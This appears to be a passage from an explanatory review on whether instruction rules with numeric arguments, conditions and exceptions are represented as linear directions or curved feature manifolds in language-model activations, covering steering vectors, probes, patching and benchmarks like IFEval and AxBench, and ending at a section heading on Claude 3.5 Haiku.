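# Can rules with arguments, conditions and exceptions be represented as directions in a language model's activation space?

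## What a rule with arguments is, and what it would mean for it to be a direction

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, transforms these lists through dozens of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. They have found that many traits of a model's behavior, such as a positive tone or a tendency to refuse requests, each correspond to a single direction in the space of those numbers. They can measure how far the model's state lies along that direction, or push the state along it to change the behavior.

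People also give models rules that do more than turn a trait up or down. "Answer in at most three sentences" contains a number, and "never use the word step" contains a word. "Refuse medical questions unless the user is a clinician" contains a condition and an exception. It is much less obvious what it would mean for one of these rules to be a direction. This matters for finding, checking or changing safety rules inside a model, since many of them have conditions and exceptions like the rule about clinicians.

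### Activations, layers and directions

A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the model computes for it there. In Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how each layer takes in a token's running activation through a linear map, computes something from it, and adds the result back. This running activation, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Some of those outputs come from attention heads, which copy information from one token's residual stream into another's. This is how the "3" in an instruction can affect words that the model writes much later.

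Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps and addition, so rotating the space, and the model's matrices to match, would not change the model's behavior. No coordinate is therefore special, and researchers look for meaning in directions instead. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·h gives how far an activation h lies along it.

Two dimensions are enough to see what steering does. Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A steering vector is a multiple of v that a researcher adds to the activation while the model runs:

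h → h + αv

With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4). Its position along v rises by α, from 2 to 5, and its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1. The method is appealing because, if tone lies along v and everything else lies perpendicular to it, a researcher can change the tone and nothing else. The same arithmetic holds in 4,096 dimensions, but it only describes the activation at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers are nonlinear, so doubling α may not double the effect on the text.

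The claim that models encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023, and complained that the literature uses it inconsistently. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, already has counterexamples (some models lay out the days of the week on a circle), while the weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues recommend stating each claim for one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. "Models represent length linearly" falls short of that standard because it specifies only the feature.

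### Four kinds of behavior

A binary trait is present or absent, and can be stronger or weaker, but has no value to fill in. A cheerful tone is an example. The rule "use no commas" also counts as a binary trait here, because it takes no arguments.

A parameterized constraint is a rule on the output that has blanks, and the values that fill the blanks are its arguments. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard collection of such rules, designed so that a program could check every answer. It has 541 prompts made from 25 types of instruction, most of which are templates with blanks. For example, "Answer with at most {N} sentences" takes a number as its argument. Numbers have an order and distances between them, so there is at least a natural guess about how a model might arrange them in activation space.

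We can't make such a guess for named arguments, such as those in IFEval's templates "Your ENTIRE response should be in {language}" and "Do not include keywords {forbidden words} in the response". Hindi isn't halfway between two other languages in any sense that helps a model write it. A researcher can list the languages a model writes well for the first template, but can't list every word or phrase a user might forbid for the second.

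Real rules often take several arguments. One IFEval template requires N paragraphs, with the i-th starting with a given word, so its arguments are N, i and the word. Even the sentence limit takes two arguments, a number and a relation, which the template sets to "at least", "around" or "at most". A model can therefore get the number right but still get the rule wrong, for example by confusing "at least 3" with "at most 3".

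A conditional rule has the form "if the condition holds, do A, otherwise B", and an exception is a named case in which a rule that would otherwise apply is switched off. Under the rule "Refuse medical questions unless the user is a clinician", the model should refuse in only one of four possible cases, when the question is medical and the user is not a clinician. Something in the model therefore has to combine the two facts. Whether a single linear readout can do this is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the logical form of the condition. None of IFEval's 25 templates contains a condition, so a good score on it is no evidence of how well a model follows conditional rules. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) names FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench as later benchmarks that go further in combining constraints.

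### Four readings of "at most n sentences"

Someone who says that a model represents "answer in at most n sentences" as a direction could mean any of four things.

The boldest claim is that a single vector v represents the rule and its length encodes n. Following the rule would then mean changing the activation h to h + (a + bn)v, for some constants a and b. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 sentences would add the same vector, bv, as raising it from 8 to 9. A researcher could therefore set the limit by scaling v, even to values of n that weren't used to fit a and b.

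A much weaker claim is that each value has its own vector, v(3), v(4) and so on, with no required relation among them. This alone is nearly trivial, because a researcher can always average some activations for each n and call the result v(n). The claim becomes substantive only if adding v(3) makes the model answer in at most three sentences. Even then, n = 17 has no vector until somebody computes one. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to compute a vector for every length and instead scaled a single vector for conciseness.

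The values could instead lie along a curve inside a small subspace. Interpretability researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. For example, n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could lie on a circle of radius one, at angles of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 degrees. The step from 1 to 2 is then the vector (−0.17, 0.30). If the values were evenly spaced on a line, adding that step to the point for 4 would give the point for 5. On the circle it gives (0, 1.29), which is 29% too far from the center and at an angle halfway between 4 and 5. The direction of the step changes with n, so "one more sentence" isn't a fixed vector.

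This reading is easy to miss because a straight line can fit a curve very well. In the toy example, the best linear function of the coordinates along the arc's chord predicts n with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.999. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A linear fit predicted the number of characters so far in a line of text with an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise between using one dimension, which is too few to keep the counts distinct, and using a separate dimension for each count, which would be wasteful. A running character count isn't an instruction, so this result leaves open whether sentence limits also lie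 on a curve.

Finally, the model might have a general vector for "limit the length" and store n elsewhere, for instance in the residual stream of the token "3" in the prompt, where attention heads can read it. Adding the general vector to a prompt without a number would then shorten answers without setting a particular limit.

| Reading | What changes in the vector when n goes from 3 to 6 | What would count against it |
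| --- | --- | --- |
| One vector whose length encodes n | Its strength | The step from 3 to 4 points in a different direction from the step from 8 to 9 |
| A separate vector v(n) for each value | All of it, in no set pattern | Adding v(3) shortens answers but doesn't set the limit at 3 |
| A point on a curve | Its position along the curve | Points between two known values don't give limits in between |
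| A general vector, with n elsewhere | Nothing | Copying the vector into another prompt brings the old limit along |

So a model's representation can be linear in one sense and not in another. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguished the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In the mathematical sense, scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity, and adding the vectors of two features represents both together. A feature whose vectors trace a curve is not one-dimensional, but it can still be mathematically linear if a change of meaning changes the vector's direction and a change of intensity changes only its length. Olah thought the mathematical property was the more fundamental. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis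 but a family".

### The measuring tools

A linear probe is a linear function fitted to read a quantity from activations. To probe for the sentence limit n, a researcher collects the activation h from many prompts with known n, then chooses a weight vector w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close to n as possible. The probe has no layers of its own, so a good fit means that the activation already contained the information in a simple form.

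Difference-in-means vectors come from pairs of prompts. In the version that Stolfo and colleagues used, each request appears twice, once bare ("List some facts about Lionel Messi") and once with the instruction attached. If h⁺ is the activation at the last token of the prompt with the instruction and h the activation without it, then over N pairs

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h)

Averaging over many requests cancels out what is specific to each one, such as the footballers, and leaves what the instruction changed. But if the instructions have limits of 2, 5 and 9 sentences, the average also blurs n, leaving at best a vector for limiting length in general. If they all have a limit of 3, the average is v(3), which doesn't separate "limit the length" from "three". The choice of prompts can therefore determine which of the four readings an experiment seems to support.

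Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the identity of the landmark matters. Because the method tests only the difference between the two prompts, it doesn't detect anything they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

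We can test whether a candidate vector carries n, the number in a sentence limit, by running the model with "at most 3" and with "at most 6", then copying the vector from the first run into the second. The answer should now stop by the third sentence if the vector carries n, but the limit should still be six if n is represented elsewhere.

The direction of copying also matters, especially for conditional rules. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish restoring a behavior, which tests whether an activation is sufficient for it, from breaking a behavior, which tests whether the activation is necessary. Suppose that a model refuses only when two signals are both on, "medical" and "not a clinician". If a researcher starts with a run in which a clinician asks about cooking and copies in either signal alone, the model still doesn't refuse. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that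 neither signal matters. If the researcher instead starts with a run that ends in a refusal, removing either signal stops the refusal.

Ablation means removing an activation h, by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset, or removing only the part of it along a unit vector v, by computing h − (v·h)v. Ablation can understate how important a component is, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up for about 70% of what was lost.

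All of these tools need a researcher who already knows what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs less guidance. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder holds the vector that each feature adds to the sum. Anthropic trained one with 13 million features. The features come without labels, and one quantity may be spread across many of them. Gurnee and colleagues used a closely related method and got ten features for the character count. Each was active over its own range of values, and together they traced out the curve.

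### Why a readable quantity may go unused

Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation, which means that a linear function can recover a feature from the activation, from representation use, which means that the rest of the model's computation depends on that feature. A probe tests only formation, so it can succeed even when the rest of the computation doesn't depend on the feature at all.

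Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 named people. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and others with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The unpenalized probe predicted birth year most accurately, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for the penalized probe that steered best (always guessing the average gives 1). They then tested each probe's direction by patching along it alone. In a run about someone born in the 1920s, for example, they replaced the activation's position along the direction with its value from a run about someone born in the 1980s, then checked which decade the model predicted. Patching along the unpenalized direction left an error of 13.7, the same as not patching, while the penalized direction reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained on the patching outcomes themselves reached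 6.4, so the penalized probe was close to the best available.

The reason is visible in a formula. Split the activations into their principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which they vary. Along each axis the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the position on that axis and the birth year, σ² is the variance along the axis, λ is the penalty and n is here the number of prompts. With λ = 0, an axis along which activations hardly vary has a tiny denominator, so a trace of chance correlation earns it a huge weight. The probe ends up pointing along axes that have almost no effect on the output.

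Part of this is ordinary overfitting. In Llama, a check on fresh data would have caught it, since the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it hadn't been fitted to. But Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, where the check didn't reveal it. On sequences held out from the fit, the unpenalized probe was still about ten times as accurate as the penalized one, but steering along it still had almost no effect.

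Probes can miss information that affects a model's output, and they can also decode information that has little or no effect on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations of object tokens could flip the model's answer, though probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from those tokens, but patching them had no influence on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating a random set flipped 1%.

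Successful steering is better evidence than a successful probe that a model uses a direction, but it doesn't show this conclusively. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read how many tokens of an answer remained, and found that pushing activations along the probe's direction made answers longer or shorter. They note that this shows the direction can control length, not that the model uses it when left undisturbed. A strong enough push may also move activations to values that never occur naturally and set off computations that ordinary prompts don't. To show that a model uses a direction when it follows "at most 3 sentences", researchers have to patch or ablate the values that activations have along that direction while the model is following the rule.

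### Three views

A model need not handle every rule in the same way. It could handle numbers one way and forbidden words another. Still, the literature offers three competing general accounts of how models represent rules.

On the linear view, an instruction adds a vector to the residual stream, and later layers respond roughly in proportion to the vector's strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes linearity in three parts: simple classifiers can read concepts from activations, moving activations along a direction steers the output, and an activation is an additive mixture of such directions. A rule with an argument would then be either a single vector whose strength is set to match the argument, or one of a family of vectors, with one for each value. Two rules applied together would be the sum of their vectors. If this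 view is right, a researcher can install a rule by adding its vector and remove it by subtracting the same vector.

On the geometric view, each value of an argument has a position on a curve, called a feature manifold, as well as a strength. Changing a limit from 3 sentences to 6 moves the activation along the curve. A straight steering vector works over short distances but drifts off the curve over long ones. The model computes by rotating, shifting and comparing curves, so that two quantities, such as the limit and the current count, line up when they match. Someone who wants to set the limit should first find the curve, then move the activation to the right point on it.

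On the circuit view, the vector selects a procedure. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors", meaning that the task representation formed in early layers determines which pathways later layers use to carry out the task. If we extend this idea to rules with arguments, the vector works like the name of a function in a program. It starts the right routine, and attention heads then fetch the argument from wherever it appears in the prompt. Rules with conditions and exceptions also fit this view, because a procedure can branch. If someone adds the vector without supplying an argument, the routine starts but the attention heads have no argument to fetch.

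## The linear view: a rule is a vector added to the model's state

The linear view grew out of arithmetic on the vectors that language models assign to words. In 2013, researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. The pattern did not always hold. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. Still, the finding suggested that a model might store the difference between two meanings as a single vector.

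Proponents of the linear view extend this from words to instructions. Suppose adding "answer in JSON" to any request shifts the model's activations by roughly the same vector. Then a researcher can compute that vector once and add it to the model's activations on a request that doesn't mention JSON, and the model should answer in JSON.

### The formal statement

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things people mean when they call a concept linear. The first is that all pairs of words differing only in that concept differ in the same direction. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the model's state changes the concept without changing other concepts. They proved that these three meanings are related under certain conditions.

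At its last layer, a model compares the activation h with an output vector g(y) for every word y in its vocabulary:

P(y) ∝ exp(h·g(y))

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore h·(g(queen) − g(king)). If g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector w, then h·w gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor, so w works as a linear probe. To steer, we need a vector v with v·w > 0, and with v·w′ = 0 for the direction w′ of every concept that can vary independently, such as English versus French. Adding cv to h then raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged.

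The vector that measures a concept (w) can differ from the vector that changes it (v). Park and colleagues related the two by redefining angles so that independent concepts are perpendicular. They estimated this new measure of angle from the covariance of the word vectors (g), which gives v = Cov(g)⁻¹w. In Llama-2-7B they found directions for a variety of concepts, and independent ones were close to perpendicular. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the second result is weaker than it looks.

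There is also a theoretical reason to expect such structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces it to training on next-word prediction, where the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, and the standard training loss both favor linear representations.

For rules with arguments, the theory is incomplete. It covers only the last layer, whereas researchers usually steer in the middle ones. It also doesn't match experimental results, and nobody has explained why. Lee and colleagues found that experiments show the clearest linear structure in middle layers, and nonlinear structure most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity.

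The other gap is that the theorems are about binary concepts. English versus French and English versus Russian don't count as independent, since a word can't switch to both French and Russian at once, so "answer in {language}" isn't a set of independent switches. Park's *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the formalism to categories by representing them as polytopes (many-dimensional polygons), and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. This suits a list of languages but helps less with limits on the number of sentences, because a polytope doesn't by itself put 4 between 3 and 5.

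### Why additive rules would be so convenient

If rules were vectors, a developer could install or adjust them without retraining the model, and storing them would take little memory. A vector for one layer of Llama-2-7B takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so a thousand rules would fit in roughly 8 megabytes.

Rules would also be easy to transfer between similar models. Two versions of a model that share most of their training probably share most of their directions, so a vector computed in one should work in the other. A monitor could take the dot product of each activation with the vector for "refuse medical questions" to check whether the rule is active before the model produces any text. An auditor could also compare an unfamiliar steering vector with a catalogue of known ones.

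For all of this, the vector has to work on nearly every input, not just on average, and leave other behavior alone. For auditing, different ways of computing the vector should also give nearly the same result.

### Turning an instruction into a vector

In October 2024, Stolfo and colleagues published an early, direct test on real instructions, using four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. For each instruction, they computed a difference-in-means vector, as described earlier, and scaled it to length one to get a direction u.

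What remains is how strongly to push. For instructions about format, Stolfo and colleagues first computed the average position along u when the instruction is present:

z̄ = (1/N) Σ h⁺·u

For a new activation h they added cu, with

c = z̄ − h·u

If z̄ is 5, the method moves an activation at position 2 up by 3, one at 4.5 up by 0.5, and one at 6 down by 1, so that all three end up at 5. Ordinary steering adds the same fixed amount to each. They steered at one layer, and did so at every token because models tend to drift away from an instruction as an answer gets longer. They picked the layer by trying several on held-out requests and checking that the text stayed fluent. If no layer helped, they didn't steer.

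The vectors seemed to contain the instructions. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output vectors to see which tokens it promoted. The JSON vector promoted opening braces and the string "json", and the lowercase vector promoted "lower" and "lowest".

They tested on 163 IFEval prompts about format, counting output language as format. With the instruction deleted from the prompt, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for example by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction left in, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time before steering, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

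Adding an instruction's vector produced a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with 50 to 80 for writing the instruction out. Either the vector misses most of what the instruction does to the model, or adding it at a single layer can't reproduce the full effect.

One of the less reliable cases was an instruction with an open argument, which told the model to end its answer with a particular sentence, such as "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The sentence varied from prompt to prompt. Stolfo and colleagues averaged over all of these prompts, and they suspect that the average lost the specific sentence. It probably did, since an average over many closing sentences can at best represent "end with a set phrase". For other arguments, they used a separate vector for each language or keyword and a general vector for brevity. They also steered for two instructions at once.

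GPT-4o judged the quality of the answers by writing five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would contain, then grading the answers on them. Steering generally lowered the score a little when the instruction was also in the prompt. It lowered the score somewhat more when the instruction was left out, about as much as putting the instruction in the prompt does alone. In a few cases the model produced nonsense or repeated itself.

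The transfer results give the linear view its strongest support. Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models and added them to the base versions. Compliance rose in both. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors worked better than vectors computed in the base model itself. This suggests that the base model can already do much of the computation needed to follow the instruction, and that tuning gives it a cleaner signal.

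### What predicts whether a vector works

The rise from 10% to 30% is an average, and results vary widely around it. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset that defines the behavior and much less on the model. For several concepts, steering failed after a reasonable change to the prompt.

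Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often steering fails on individual inputs. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set testing one behavior. For example, a question on short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behavior, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 questions, added it to the model's state on 500 others, and checked whether the model's preference moved toward the intended answer. It moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% for the best behavior to 50% for the worst.

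More data wouldn't fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the work, found that for most behaviors about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500.

Agreement among the individual differences did predict success. Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular). Adding the average supplies only the small component that the two differences share, because the larger components cancel. If the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.95. Behaviors whose differences were more closely aligned had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

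A related predictor was how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

Braun concludes that steering fails where one direction is too simple an approximation to the behavior. This is plausible, and it would mean that steering may also fail for rules with exceptions, whose examples require the model to do different things. But low agreement could also mean that the questions in a dataset don't measure a single behavior. Braun also found other directions that separated the two kinds of answer even where steering worked poorly. This is only weak evidence that the behavior is linear, because the classifiers had 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points, whatever their labels.

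*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) looks for a way to predict the effect of steering without steering. The method applies the model's final readout to an activation from a middle layer, as if it came from the last layer, and scores each concept by the share of prompts on which the top-ranked word is correct. Over 24 binary concepts in five models, the best score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. A concept about continents scored 0.70, and steering in Llama-8B raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one point.

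Billa's explanation is that the readout is roughly linear, so a vector changes the output to the extent that, after passing through the readout, it points at the desired word. Some concepts scored near zero in layers where a small nonlinear network could still recover them, and averaged vectors had no effect in those layers. But the predictor's correlation fell to 0.18 on a mixed set of tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, and every answer was a single token. JSON fits the explanation well because it has characteristic tokens. However, Stolfo and colleagues could shorten answers with a vector for brevity, which has no characteristic tokens, so pointing at the right word can't fully explain rules that govern an entire text.

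### Why the same vector helps one input and harms another

The simplest explanation is that different inputs require different changes to the model's state. Adding a third difference, (−1, 2), to the pair (3, 1) and (3, −1) changes the average to (1.67, 0.67). The dot product of this average with the third difference is −0.33, so the vector helps the first two inputs but pushes the third slightly in the wrong direction.

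In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still treat concepts as directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a model may need more concepts than that. If three concept directions lie in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, pushing the activation one unit along the first also moves it 0.5 along the second and −0.5 along the third. If the input was already close to expressing the second concept, the push may cause the model to express that concept instead of the first.

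For each input, Gao and colleagues define the axis of the cylinder as the straight line from the input's activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will have a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part can point at any angle around the axis. At some angles it reinforces the target concept, and at others it strengthens competing concepts that delay or suppress the target. Two inputs can therefore respond differently to the same vector even if it lies equally close to both of their axes.

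They tested this on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They also proved that when there are more concepts than dimensions, the axis and the steering vector together aren't enough to determine which angles help. As predicted, inputs with similar axes didn't respond to similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034).

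The first result supports the hypothesis. The missing correlation is weaker evidence, because it fits any account in which the outcome depends on something the axis leaves out, including accounts with curves or branching procedures. The theorem doesn't rule out predicting the outcome from the full activation. The hypothesis also preserves the linear view only in a much weaker form. Concepts remain directions, but a developer who adds the vector for a safety rule can't tell from the vector which requests it will fail on.

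### Whether an auditor could recognize a rule's vector

Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.07 are almost perpendicular, so an auditor who had only one of them wouldn't recognize the other, although both push the model toward the same behavior.

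Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used a sparse autoencoder to break steering vectors into features and checked whether those features matched the concepts the vectors were meant to steer. The study covered 950 concepts and four steering methods in Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly more often than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behavior came from training, and they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because its features often have shallow or inaccurate labels. Either way, working out what an unknown vector does is much harder than the linear view implies.

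### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering methods with prompting the model. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the test was to make two Gemma 2 models include the concept in answers to unrelated requests. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, addressed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

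| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Steering toward it (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference-in-means vector was the best detector but steered the model poorly. The probe was almost as good at detection and even worse at steering. These results are encouraging for an auditor who knows which concept to look for, but not for a developer who wants to install a rule by adding its vector.

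Steering methods have improved since. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models with 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's score. The strongest, A-PSR, raised the expression of a concept in the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2. But any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused a larger average loss across eleven other scores.

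Yang and colleagues also tested the vectors, which they had built from English examples, on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the difference-in-means vector brought out the concept about as strongly as before, but it reduced relevance to the request by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 before. Prompting reduced relevance by 0.20 points, compared with 0.11 before.

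### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the linear view can say that most of this evidence counts against computing the vector by averaging rather than against linearity. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single vector per concept, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference-in-means vector. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that steering can still improve. Yang and colleagues add that steering, unlike prompting, has an adjustable strength, and that increasing it can produce stronger effects than a prompt does.

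A linear probe may also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. The warning is fair, but a defender of the linear view can repeat it after any failure, so it helps only if they also propose a better feature to test.

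The success of A-PSR doesn't clearly support the linear view. A learned gate sets the steering strength at each token based on the activation there, so the method is a small conditional procedure built around a direction rather than the addition of a constant vector.

The best reply is that comparing an added vector with a prompt tests the vector as a tool for control, while the linear view is a claim about how the model represents rules. A prompt also works by changing activations, but it changes them at every layer, and attention heads can still attend to its tokens as the model generates text. One vector at one layer could therefore represent a rule accurately and still be a poor way to impose it. This defense is easier to accept for "use lowercase" than for "end with this sentence", because if the model has to retrieve the sentence from the prompt, the vector at that layer doesn't contain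 the whole rule.

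## The geometric view: the values of an argument lie on a curve

A rule such as "use lowercase" may need only one vector, but a rule with an argument, such as a number, a date or a line width, also needs a way to arrange the argument's possible values. On the geometric view, these values lie on a curve, or feature manifold, rather than on a straight line, which would be the simplest arrangement. Changing the value means moving along the curve.

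### Seven days on a circle

The best-known example is a circle for the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it, and another for the months of the year, by using sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*). When they moved the activation around the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to arithmetic problems with days and months changed predictably.

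Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day 51.4 degrees further around. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Adding half the steering vector from Monday to Thursday moves Monday to the midpoint, (0.05, 0.22). The midpoint has the expected angle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 0.22 from the center, while every day is at distance 1.

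Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product between the activation and that day's point. Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.90 halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, but only 0.20 halfway along the straight path, where a word unrelated to weekdays could more easily outscore them.

Short straight steps stay much closer to the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the center. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers models between personas, also found that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the manifold is almost flat. To indicate where a curved path will help, it divides the distance along the manifold by the straight-line distance. On the circle of days, this ratio is 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday and 1.38 from Monday to Thursday.

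### Which values take which shape

Other quantities take other shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested candidate shapes against each other. For each shape they wrote down how far apart any two values should be, looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced those distances, and checked the fit on prompts they had held out. For a circle, the distance between two dates is

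d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the gap between them as a fraction of a year. December 31 and January 1 are then almost at the same point, whereas on a line they would be at opposite ends.

Calendar dates fitted a circle best, and years of the 20th century usually fitted a semicircle. Intervals, such as how often someone waters the plants, fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. Tiblias and colleagues caution that their examples were spaced logarithmically, which may have produced the logarithmic fit. Several shapes often fitted almost equally well.

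The shape also depended on the question. When the model read sentences about people's birthdays, its representations of the dates formed a circle if it had to say who was oldest, but separate clusters if it had to say who was born in summer. If arguments of rules behave like this, a curve fitted on one kind of prompt may be wrong for another.

Tiblias and colleagues also added noise to the two-dimensional subspace they had found for dates, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's answers. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on the subspace for dates, but the test can't show that it depends on the dates being arranged in a circle, because noise would damage any arrangement of dates there.

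### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

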